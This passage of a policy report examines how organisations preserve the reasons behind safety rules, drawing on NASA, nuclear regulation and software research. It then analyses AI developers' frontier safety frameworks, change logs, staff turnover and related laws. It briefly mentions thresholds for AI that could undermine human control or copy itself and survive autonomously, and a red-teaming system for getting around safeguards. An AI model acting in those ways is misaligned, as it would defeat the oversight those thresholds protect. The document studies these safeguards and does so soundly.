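NASA's lessons database cost $782,000 in fiscal year 2011. From 2006 to 2009, the agency's centres together added an average of 21 lessons a year, so if spending was similar then, each lesson cost about $37,000. Centres that received more money did not clearly produce more lessons. Between fiscal years 2008 and 2010, the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed 5 lessons, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 and contributed 35. The comparison is unfair to Glenn, because some of its money paid for knowledge sharing across the whole agency and the laboratory added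 funds of its own, but it still suggests that local habits mattered more than the budget from headquarters.

NASA's rules also became weaker. The 2002 and 2005 rules required managers to contribute lessons throughout a project, for example at major milestones. From 2007, managers only had to contribute them at the end. A project can last many years and change managers several times, so whoever closes it may know little about the early decisions. In a 2009 letter, NASA's Chief Engineer and its head of safety urged teams to hold a workshop right after each major piece of work, while their memories were fresh. The Chief Engineer later acknowledged that the letter had produced no measurable improvement.

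The auditors questioned whether the database was worth the money, and the Chief Engineer replied that it was. Usage figures can't settle this, because if a failed mission costs $500 million, the database would pay for itself by preventing one failure about every 600 years. But a lesson can only prevent a failure if someone finds it in time, and 12 of the 28 managers never looked in the database. Six of the ten centres also didn't link lessons to their engineering standards, which engineers have to consult anyway.

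NASA's engineers made little use of the database, but they also learned from one another in other ways. One manager's team applied its lessons to the next satellite in the same series. Others spoke at conferences and forums. These methods work well while the same people are still building similar spacecraft, but they may pass little on to a team that starts after a long break.

### Experiments on written design reasons

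Software engineers have tested more directly whether written reasons help. Software often outlasts the teams that write it, and researchers can assign the same change to people with and without a design rationale, which is a record of why the original designers made their choices.

In 2000, Lars Bratthall, Enrico Johansson and Björn Regnell ran an experiment in which 17 people from industry and universities predicted which parts of two complex control systems a proposed change would affect. For one system, participants with a design rationale were significantly faster and more accurate. For the other, the results were inconclusive. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers prepared the rationale after the systems were designed, so the result is weak evidence of how good a rationale busy designers would write during a project.

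Davide Falessi and colleagues reported a larger experiment in 2006. Fifty master's students, working alone and in teams, made design decisions after the requirements changed. Those with a record of the earlier reasoning made better decisions but were no faster. For a safety rule, that would still be worthwhile, since a wrong change usually does far more harm than an extra hour of reading.

A full record takes a lot of work to write, so Falessi and other colleagues later studied which parts people need. In two experiments with 75 master's students, published in 2013, the value of an item depended on its type and the task. An assumption might be essential for one kind of change and irrelevant to another. Recording only the items that people needed at least half the time would have cut the documentation roughly in half.

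That is sensible for ordinary software but riskier for a safety limit, because engineers may need to know a particular assumption only once in 30 years, when someone proposes removing the limit. People who write safety records should therefore consider how serious a mistake would be as well as how often someone will need the information.

These experiments support the idea that written reasons help people who have them at hand. They don't reproduce what happens over decades, when records go out of date and people forget they exist. The NRC had a rationale, but its new reviewers would have been in the experiments' group without one.

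### Who pays for a written reason

People often stop recording reasons because the work benefits someone else. In 1988, the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin identified the same problem as a cause of failure in group software, which often required extra work from people who gained nothing from it.

Suppose an engineer needs two hours to write down why she chose a limit. Suppose also that there is a 30 percent chance a successor will need the explanation, and that it would then save 20 hours. On average, the two hours of writing save the company six. But the engineer loses two hours, probably just before a deadline. She may have left by the time anyone benefits, and if the record prevents a bad change, her manager may never hear about it.

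A project manager in NASA OIG's survey described recording lessons as "essentially unfunded scope" in projects already short of time and money. NASA disbanded the team soon after launch, partly to save money and partly because other projects needed its people, which left nobody with both the knowledge and a budget for writing it down.

The branch in the NRC OIG audit had a similar problem with training material. Three experienced employees remembered seeing a draft and thought it would help newer staff, but not themselves. Staff finalized the material in April 2018 but never fully adopted it. Material that only newcomers need can easily be given low priority if experienced employees decide how to spend the branch's time.

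Giving engineers paid time to write would address part of this. NASA's experience suggests that a letter asking for more effort is not enough. Another approach is to require the record before the author can get something they want. For example, under the US rules for changing a plant without the NRC's approval, an engineer must write down why the change doesn't need approval. The engineer benefits immediately because the change can then go ahead. But people may write just enough to get permission, so someone has to check that the explanation would make sense to an outsider.

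### Language models as writers and librarians

Language models could make recording reasons easier for both the author and the company. A model can draft a rationale from meeting notes, messages and earlier versions of a document, and the author can then correct it. If that takes the engineer in the example 15 minutes instead of two hours, the company can get the record written with much less persuasion or money.

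The people who made a decision need to check any summary of the reasons for it. Two teams may have settled on a limit as a compromise, each with its own technical arguments. A fluent summary could present one side's arguments as the reason and leave out the bargaining, which would lead a later reader to trust the limit more than the teams did. The teams can spot this within minutes, but their successors probably can't.

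Other tools help readers search existing records. Los Alamos uses Terrier to search its archive of weapons documents, and Pacific Gas and Electric began installing a search tool from Atomic Canyon at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California in late 2024. Such tools could have helped the NRC's reviewers find the earlier justifications by asking a question, without having to know where to look. But faster searches alone don't show that engineers find the right reason.

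Language models can also generate reasons where no record exists. In 2025, Xiyu Zhou and colleagues asked five models to explain the decisions in 100 software design problems from the websites Stack Overflow and GitHub, then compared the answers with reasons given by human experts. The models reproduced roughly two-thirds of the experts' arguments. Only about a quarter of the models' arguments matched one of the experts', but the researchers considered most of the others helpful and only a few percent potentially misleading.

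Any sound argument can help someone choose a design, but someone who wants to know why an earlier team chose a design needs the argument that team relied on. Models have improved greatly since that test, but even a perfect model can only infer a reason that nobody recorded, and a more capable model will produce a more convincing inference.

An engineer might ask a model why the slow controller from the 1970s has a delay when the archive contains no answer. The model might suggest that the designers wanted to keep brief disturbances from shutting the reactor down. This is plausible, but if the delay actually protected a valve from opening too quickly, the engineer could install a controller that filters out disturbances in another way and damage the valve.

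The error could then become permanent. If the engineer copies the suggestion into the design-bases document, later searches will return it as part of the plant's records, and readers will have no sign that a model supplied the reason decades after the decision.

A plant can reduce this danger by requiring the tool to quote the passage that supports each reason and identify the document and its date. The engineer should open the document, since a model can misread a passage or attach it to the wrong limit. If the tool finds no supporting passage, it should report that and label any suggestion as an inference.

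## How do AI developers pass on the reasons behind their safety policies now?

AI developers disclose very little about how people who write safety provisions brief their successors. These briefings may be good, and developers may also have internal records of their reasons, since large technology companies keep drafts, messages and meeting notes. Outsiders can only check how much a newcomer could learn from what the companies publish, mainly the safety frameworks, their change logs and a few accompanying posts.

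### One threshold in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set a threshold for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April and was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

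OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach. In May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet new legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. The company was still applying the *Preparedness Framework* that August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model.

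The table compares the companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
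| Stated reason | None apart from the harm in the definition | Attacks by non-state groups would become more likely and frequent | Some of these weapons are hard to defend against, so a stolen model could do great damage |
| Stated assumption | Attackers are more likely to get around the safeguards than to steal the model (2025 change log) | Help counts only if it goes beyond the tools available in 2021 | The people who would gain most are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft |
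| Condition for a change | None specific to this threshold | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Google may adjust the security level if, for example, equally capable public models have weaker security |
| Owner | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them | The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and company leaders decide | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates |

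Google's format most resembles the Bases in a nuclear plant's technical specifications. Google lists a recommended security level and a rationale beside each critical threshold. The thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation all have the same recommended level, 2+, but for different reasons. For cyberattacks, Google expects automated defences to adapt and thinks tighter security would hinder innovation too much. For manipulation, it expects harm to develop more slowly and society to have other defences.

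These reasons would help someone revise the levels. If amateur thieves became much better at breaking into computer systems, that would undermine the argument for keeping weapons-capable models at 2+, which rests on the assumption that the people who would gain most are unskilled thieves. It would affect the argument about manipulation less, because that argument depends on how quickly harm spreads.

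The rationale still leaves gaps. Google raised all three security levels to 2+ in April 2026, partly to protect against insiders, according to its change log. But the rationale for the weapons threshold discusses only how capable outside attackers are, so an engineer who read it without the change log might conclude that background checks and insider-threat teams were unnecessary. Google also explains the security level in more detail than the threshold itself, and it gives no figure for "severe scale".

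None of the companies explains why it chose its baseline for measuring how much a model helps. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. For its separate threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI may have chosen 2021 because it came before ChatGPT, but that is a guess. A successor who thought the year was out of date might change it to 2026. A new model would then look much safer, because the baseline would include the help that existing models give.

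Anthropic states most clearly who is in charge of its policy. Its Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy and makes judgment calls about what it means, which is part of what a design authority does at a nuclear plant. But the policy doesn't name the people who worked out each threshold, so a new officer would still have to find out whom to ask.

OpenAI commits to documenting, for each model it approves, why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. This resembles a rationale record, but it covers decisions about models, so a colleague would need a different document to learn why the threshold refers to people with basic training.

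### What the change logs explain

Anthropic keeps the most detailed change log of the three companies. Its entry for October 2024 alone explains about a dozen changes. The table shows how much the companies have published about some of the provisions they dropped or changed.

| Change | Published reason |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: the longest interval between full assessments rose from three months to six | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing and better methods |
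| Anthropic, October 2024: a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically | At the levels first considered, the ability would not have required them |
| Anthropic, March 2025: it dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion was no longer a tracked risk | It didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm |
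| Anthropic, February 2026: it gave up an unconditional promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards | If one company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace |
| Google, April 2026: a threshold for deceptive reasoning moved from the critical class to a lower one | None in the change log |

The opening example of a fourfold test trigger had a real counterpart. From October 2024, Anthropic required a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Anthropic explained in the log why it chose six months over three, but not why it chose a factor of four. The current policy has no such trigger.

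Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, just over a year after publishing it. The review, included in a running list of updates (Anthropic, 2026), describes two cases in which the policy's wording left its requirements unclear. In one, staff finished a round of tests three days late under a policy that defined the testing interval ambiguously. The company says the new text clarifies the interval. In the other, staff replaced some of the tests listed in the policy, and it was unclear whether they should have amended the policy as well.

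### A threshold rewritten twice in five months

A good change log can preserve why a policy's wording changed, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, the policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress.

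Before the July revision, Anthropic also considered a case in which AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stays steady because other sources of progress are running out. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend gives less reason to expect acceleration. In the change log, Anthropic adds that the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, and admits that this has been hard to define. A successor can therefore learn the rule's purpose and an interpretation that Anthropic rejected.

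The company soon had to apply it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic amended its share prospectus on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the first concerns the company's overall progress, including progress it expects, while the second concerns a single model. The policy counts both expected and observed progress.

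### The largest change has the shortest entry

The previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Under the current policy, it commits to delay in more limited circumstances, such as when it clearly leads its competitors, though it says it may also pause in other circumstances.

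The change log covers this rewrite in two sentences and links to a separate post for the reasons. The policy's introduction gives the main argument, that a company pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

A newcomer can therefore learn why Anthropic gave up its central promise, but can't easily find out what happened to each smaller provision. The company publishes marked-up copies for four of its minor revisions but none for the rewrites of 2024 and 2026. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but without one or a list of deletions, a newcomer has to compare two long documents. Readers also have to follow a link to get the full explanation, and that link may stop working long before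 anyone needs it.

Anthropic does better with its safety goals, because its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves those it has completed or substantially changed. One entry covers a goal to build an internal system for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards. It gives the goal's original wording, the reason for it, the target date and how confident the company was of success. It also records that Anthropic finished the work on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. One of the utilities in Imbro's survey kept its lapsed commitments in a separate database for a similar purpose.

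Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including changes to the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. This gives a successor another source, but the record of one provision may then be spread across a policy, a web page and a report.

### Additions are easier to find than deletions

Google's change log for its Frontier Safety Framework lists six changes in version 3.1 but gives a purpose for only one, the stronger security level. For the three earlier versions, it gives dates but no list of changes. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), adds that the company introduced the new lower class of thresholds to spot less extreme risks sooner.

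That explains why the class exists, but not why it includes deceptive reasoning. Version 2.0 had a critical threshold for a model whose stealth and awareness of its situation could let it seriously undermine human control. Version 3.1 uses almost the same definition for a threshold in the lower class, where Google applies less demanding procedures. In the change log, Google says only that it merged the misalignment category with the one for AI research. There may be a good reason, such as starting lighter checks earlier, but a newcomer could not confirm it from the log.

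OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents that year's revision as a clearer and stronger policy. Fortune (2025) highlighted what the company had loosened. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. It would now consider releasing a high-risk model after taking precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar.

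OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi quotes the company's reason, that persuasion did not fit the criteria for severe harm, and finds it unconvincing. The original framework had set the critical level for persuasion at content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which seems severe enough to deserve a longer explanation.

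OpenAI brought back a similar risk, "harmful manipulation", in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it argues that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing before release. An employee who read only the 2025 framework would think that OpenAI had stopped treating manipulation as a severe risk, while one who read only the 2026 framework would not know that the company had once removed it.

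### Reasons written for a model

Developers can explain their rules at length when the explanation is useful to them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI model, Claude, which describes how Claude should behave and gives reasons for much of this guidance. Anthropic said that models need to understand the reasons because a model given only a list of rules may apply them badly in unforeseen situations. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document for its models, also explains the purpose of many of its rules.

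A new employee needs the reasons behind a safety framework for much the same purpose. But Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so the people who write it can benefit from a good explanation within months, while someone who writes a threshold may have left by the time an explanation helps anyone. The constitution therefore shows that the company can write down its reasons, but not that anyone has the time or incentive to do so for each provision of the framework.

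### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must describe what it redacted, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

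California's law requires developers to give reasons only for changes, so a developer could leave a threshold unexplained for as long as it stays the same. A US reactor operator, by contrast, has to summarize the reasons for its limits when it first proposes them. California's law also doesn't specify how detailed a justification must be, so a short paragraph may be enough.

SB 53's duty to justify changes may not cover the documents that matter most to a successor. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the law, and Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate compliance document. If a company rewrote its own safety policy but left its SB 53 document unchanged, the law would probably not require a justification. Anthropic has promised to log changes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* anyway, but it could withdraw that promise.

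The European Union asks for more in its July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. When a signatory updates its framework, it must record how and why the framework changed in a change log, with a version number and date. It must also give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a fuller version of the framework than the public one.

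Signatories must also keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessments and be able to justify certain choices of method. They don't have to keep this information in one place, because they can gather it when the AI Office asks for it. That saves work, but it could leave the reasons scattered across several teams' files until then. The code also requires signatories to state when a justification for a model's risks would no longer hold, and OpenAI repeats this requirement almost word for word.

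The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models in August 2026, so it is too early to know how closely it will read the explanations. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. None of these laws requires a company to interview the author of a provision before that person leaves.

Outside evaluators are there to check an AI company's work, but those who stayed for several years might also remember why it had changed a rule. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. He proposes making them a legal requirement and notes that a White House accord supports similar steps across the industry.

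### How long the authors stay

The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there two years later, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. If people kept leaving at the same rate, 57 percent of Anthropic's hires and 37 percent of OpenAI's would remain after five years. These figures are rough because they cover all kinds of staff and predate the industry's rapid growth in 2026.

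Managers at a nuclear plant can predict most retirements. AI developers get less warning of departures, because few of their staff are near retirement and a researcher can move to a competitor within weeks. The companies are also young. Lamar Woodley, the transformer expert at the TVA, had worked there for 33 years when he trained his successor. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so no one at either company has even half that much experience of its decisions.

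Responsibility for OpenAI's framework has changed hands several times. Aleksander Madry led the preparedness team when OpenAI (2023) issued the first version that December. CNBC reported in July 2024 that the company had moved him to another role. Lilian Weng, its vice president of research and safety, announced in November 2024 that she was leaving. By mid-2025, Madry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had taken a different job at the company. In December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness.

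Not every change of this kind loses knowledge. Madry and Candela stayed at OpenAI when they changed roles, so colleagues could still ask them questions. In October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer role passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan. Anca Dragan and Helen King, two of the three people who announced Google DeepMind's first framework in 2024, also announced version 3.0 in 2025.

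Dismissals can be more disruptive because they may leave no time for a handover. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

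The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts don't show who is right. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, and he may still have broken a rule in how he did it. But if the researchers' fear is justified, the effect on how staff record the reasons for policies could last longer than the effect of losing three people. A good record includes the objections colleagues raised and why the company overruled them, but staff who worry about their jobs may leave those out.

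Moving a team can also make its knowledge harder to reach, even if the team stays intact. In August 2026, Google announced that it would move a 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that the team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, critics feared that the move would reduce the team's access and independence.

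The team keeps its own expertise, but it may hear less about why researchers made a decision if it no longer works beside them. A British nuclear operator that transferred key safety responsibilities in this way would have to assess the change first and notify the regulator. Google faced no comparable requirement under SB 53 or the EU code.

### Policies that change every few months

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Google published four versions of its own in 23 months. By contrast, a pressure limit at a nuclear plant may stay the same for decades.

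Frequent revision can help preserve the reasons behind a policy. The people who wrote the previous version are often still at the company when someone proposes a change, and each proposal gives colleagues a chance to ask why a provision exists. Readers asked about Anthropic's research threshold within weeks, while the people who wrote it could still explain what they had meant.

But frequent revision also gives authors more decisions to explain and less time to explain each one. A threshold can go through several versions, each reflecting a different compromise. Someone who joined Anthropic in August 2026 would need to know about the discussions in February, April and July to understand the wording in force. If the company kept only an explanation of the latest wording, an employee might restore an older version without knowing why it had failed.

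### Secrecy and lawsuits

Some of the reasons can't be public because they could help an attacker. Companies also want to hide their training methods from competitors. Anthropic allows itself to redact parts of its risk reports to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or to meet legal obligations. Since July 2026, it has had to note each redaction in the public version.

Secrecy also limits what employees can read. Anthropic used to promise complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. In July 2026, it reduced this to at least 200 employees and promised the others a version with minimal redactions. According to the change log, some information is too sensitive to share widely as the company grows. Two hundred readers is still far more than the one or two people who understand an old system at a power plant. But the reports mainly explain the company's current risks,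 and far fewer people may see the argument that led to a particular threshold.

Former employees can fill only some of the gaps. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop its former employees from raising safety concerns in public, but they may still have to keep technical details confidential. An outsider who asks them why a threshold has a certain value may therefore not get a full answer.

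Lawsuits give developers another reason to write less down. In the United States, each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, including drafts, chat messages and private notes. In January 2026, a federal court released passages from the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The passages were about OpenAI's corporate structure, not its safety thresholds, but employees at any developer could conclude that their own frank notes might be used in court.

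Lawyers suing a company would want its record of why it chose a threshold. Suppose two researchers argued for a stricter limit, managers chose a looser one, and someone was later harmed. A lawyer could use the record to show that the company knew about the danger. The utilities in Imbro's survey similarly worried that fuller design records would give them more discrepancies to report. But if the company had considered the researchers' objection and tested the alternative, it could also use the record to defend itself, and would have much less evidence without it.

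Disclosure rules can also lead developers to reveal their reasons. A misleading statement in Anthropic's prospectus, a legal document for investors, could lead to claims against the company, so Anthropic had to describe the research threshold carefully in the November amendment. The amendment disclosed that the decision was based on expected progress, not on the abilities of current models.

A company can protect some discussions by involving its lawyers, because US courts generally keep confidential requests for legal advice out of evidence. To preserve that protection, the company has to restrict who sees the documents. A researcher who takes over responsibility for a safety threshold two years later may therefore not be allowed to read the best explanation of it.

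## Which practices could an AI developer adopt, and what would they cost?

An AI developer could adapt six practices from nuclear power: rationale records, a named policy authority, critical-knowledge audits, handovers with overlap, early interviews and safety reviews of reorganizations. Rationale records matter most for preserving the reasons behind policies, because people can still read them after everyone involved has left. The other five practices mainly help a company write good records and make sure someone uses them.

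AI governance researchers have already proposed parts of this, mostly for developers' published text. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) pairs a model commitment with the danger it is meant to contain, the spread of expertise in weapons of mass destruction. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment.

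### A rationale record for each provision

Software teams already use a suitable format called the architecture decision record, a short document that gives a decision, its context and its consequences. Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026), in *One Size Fits All?*, compared five templates and had 33 students write records with the best two. A template of three to five short paragraphs scored higher than a one-page template that also compares the options. But the scores mostly measured speed, ease of writing and the students' willingness to recommend the template. The study did not test whether a later reader could use the records, and some students thought the longer template left less room for ambiguity. The longer template is probably worth the extra writing when an AI developer records a decision about a safety threshold.

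*Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that such formats have no place for who made the decision, what it covers, what it does not establish, or how someone can challenge it. The sample record below includes these items. Its company, threshold and figures are all invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Provision | We apply our stricter safeguards before releasing any model with which at least 20 percent of beginners complete a harmless practice task in a laboratory. |
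| Purpose | To keep people with basic training from getting the practical help that an experienced biologist could give them. |
| Assumed threat | One person or a small group using the released model. They have a science degree but little laboratory experience, and they have not stolen the model. |
| Evidence | In a trial with 60 beginners per group, 5 percent completed the task with a search engine and 12 percent with our previous model. |
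| Why 20 percent | The safety team proposed 15 and the product team 25. We compromised. Nobody has measured the point at which the danger becomes severe. |
| Rejected alternatives | A written exam, because models already answer nearly every question correctly. A limit of 10 percent, because a trial of this size can't reliably tell 10 from 5. |
| Conditions for change | Lower the limit if a larger trial can measure smaller effects, or if the practice task turns out to be harder than the work it stands for. Replace the task if its details leak. A competitor's release is not a reason to raise the limit. |
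| Dissent | One biologist wanted 10 percent, because a single successful attacker is enough. The committee overruled her because of the measurement problem and promised a trial with 500 people per group by June. |
| Limits | Covers released models, not internal use. A result below 20 percent doesn't show that the model is safe in the hands of trained biologists. |
| Decided by | Safety committee, 6 votes to 2, 14 September 2026 |
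| Owner | Head of biological risk policy. The deputy also has the full trial data. Any employee can request a review and will get a written answer within 30 days. |

If the next model scores 22 percent and a manager proposes raising the limit to 25, a successor can see from the record that the committee has already considered 25 and that none of the conditions for a change has occurred. The successor can also work out from the size of the trial that a result of 20 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a score of 18 would have been little more reassuring than 22. But the manager can also cite the record, which shows that the limit was a compromise, and may have the better argument.

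A developer needs a fixed list of its commitments before it can write records about them. Zhu counted 41 commitments in OpenAI's first framework, 33 and 39 in two versions of Google's, and between 61 and 73 in three versions of Anthropic's. A company could give each commitment a permanent number, so that readers can still find its record after editors move or reword the commitment.

Such a list would also help during a rewrite. Zhu examined eight revisions that developers had publicly explained. For 64 percent of the material changes, readers could not have learned from the explanation that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30 percent, the developer did not mention even the general group of commitments. For example, Anthropic's explanation of its February 2026 rewrite did not mention that the company had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that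 might need stronger safeguards. If every provision had a record, editors would have to mark each provision as kept, changed or dropped and give a reason, which would produce most of the list of changes that Zhu wants developers to publish.

Zhu's percentages are somewhat uncertain. Language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and their codes often differed on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part. But using different coders changed the main results by only a few points.

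Records can become outdated, as a plant's drawings can, when someone changes a provision and forgets to update its explanation. A company can prevent this by refusing to publish a new version until the two match. Getting people to write the records at all is harder. The architects interviewed for *Software Architecture Decision-Making Practices and Challenges* (2016) valued written reasons but would not accept a time-consuming process, because most of their projects were already short of time. The main cost for an AI developer would also be the time staff spend writing.

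### A named policy authority

An AI developer could give its safety framework a policy authority, similar to the design authority for a nuclear plant. The policy authority would keep records of the reasons for the framework's provisions, decide what unclear provisions mean, and check each proposed change against the recorded reasons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already does part of this job.

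OpenAI gives a similar role to a committee, the Safety Advisory Group. A spokesperson said in 2025 that the group's leaders serve one-year terms, to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation can leave a company with several people who know the reasons for its safety policies, but only if former leaders stay. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group at the time, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, has also left. Whoever holds the role therefore needs a deputy with the same access to information.

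The authority must be able to delay a change until its record is complete, and to see evidence that the company keeps from most staff. A developer may be reluctant to give that much power to someone who isn't also responsible for releasing models. But combining the two jobs would break the British regulator's rule that nobody should both run an activity and oversee it.

Without the power to delay a change, the authority could only keep and retrieve records. Colleagues may also stop learning the reasons because one person always knows them, which would leave the company with another employee it can't replace. The role would take perhaps a tenth of a senior person's time at a company with few revisions, and half at one that revises its policy every few months.

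### A critical-knowledge audit without retirement dates

The TVA's formula works badly for a young team because almost everyone gets the lowest attrition risk factor. A developer could instead use the chance that someone will leave the company or change jobs within it in the next year.

The table scores an invented policy team both ways. The new score is the position risk factor multiplied by the yearly chance in percent.

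| Team member | Position factor | Attrition factor | Original total | Yearly chance of leaving | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who plans to retire in the fourth calendar year | 3 | 3 | 9 | 10% | 30 |
| Editor whose contract ends in the third calendar year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10% | 20 |
| Biologist who wrote the weapons thresholds | 5 | 1 | 5 | 30% | 150 |
| Engineer who designed the rules for when to test | 4 | 1 | 4 | 35% | 140 |
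| Analyst who shares most of the work with a colleague | 3 | 1 | 3 | 20% | 60 |

The original formula ranks the lawyer and the editor first and puts all five people in the lowest priority band. With the yearly chances of leaving, the biologist and the engineer move to the top. If the five leave or stay independently of one another, the team has about a 70 percent chance of losing at least one of them within a year.

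The yearly chances are guesses, but a company can base its own estimates on its records. SignalFire's retention estimates imply that 11 to 18 percent of new hires at the three leading developers leave each year. Sought-after researchers may leave more often. In July 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

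Asking managers to guess who will leave could do harm. They might stop giving important work to someone they suspect of job hunting, or assume that an employee who criticizes the company is likely to leave. It would be safer to assign everyone the same chance of leaving, say 20 percent, unless they have announced a departure. The ranking then depends only on the position factor, except for known departures, which can distort it. If the lawyer were certain to retire this year, the lawyer's score would be 300, twice the biologist's, although the lawyer's knowledge is easier to replace. The developer should therefore follow the IAEA's instruction to make a plan for everyone with a position factor of 5, whatever their total score.

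Managers could set the position factor using a scale from the IAEA's self-assessment. A 1 means the knowledge is documented and several people in the department have it. A 4 means it is undocumented and nobody else in the organization has it, but someone elsewhere in the industry does. A 5 means nobody else in the industry has it either. General expertise in biological weapons would score at most 4, since governments and other companies employ such experts. Knowledge of why one company chose 20 percent could easily score 5, because no competitor can supply it.

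An audit of a small team takes little time. It can fail if managers don't know who worked out a provision, since the person who presented it to the board may not have done the analysis. Managers can check by asking each team member whom they would call with a question about the provision.

### A handover with overlap

A provision's owner should overlap with their successor before changing jobs. The two would review the rationale records together, and the successor would explain each important provision in their own words, as the receiving doctor does at the end of an I-PASS handover. The owner could then describe a plausible change, such as replacing the practice task with a cheaper one, and ask what might go wrong. Wrong answers would show which records need more detail.

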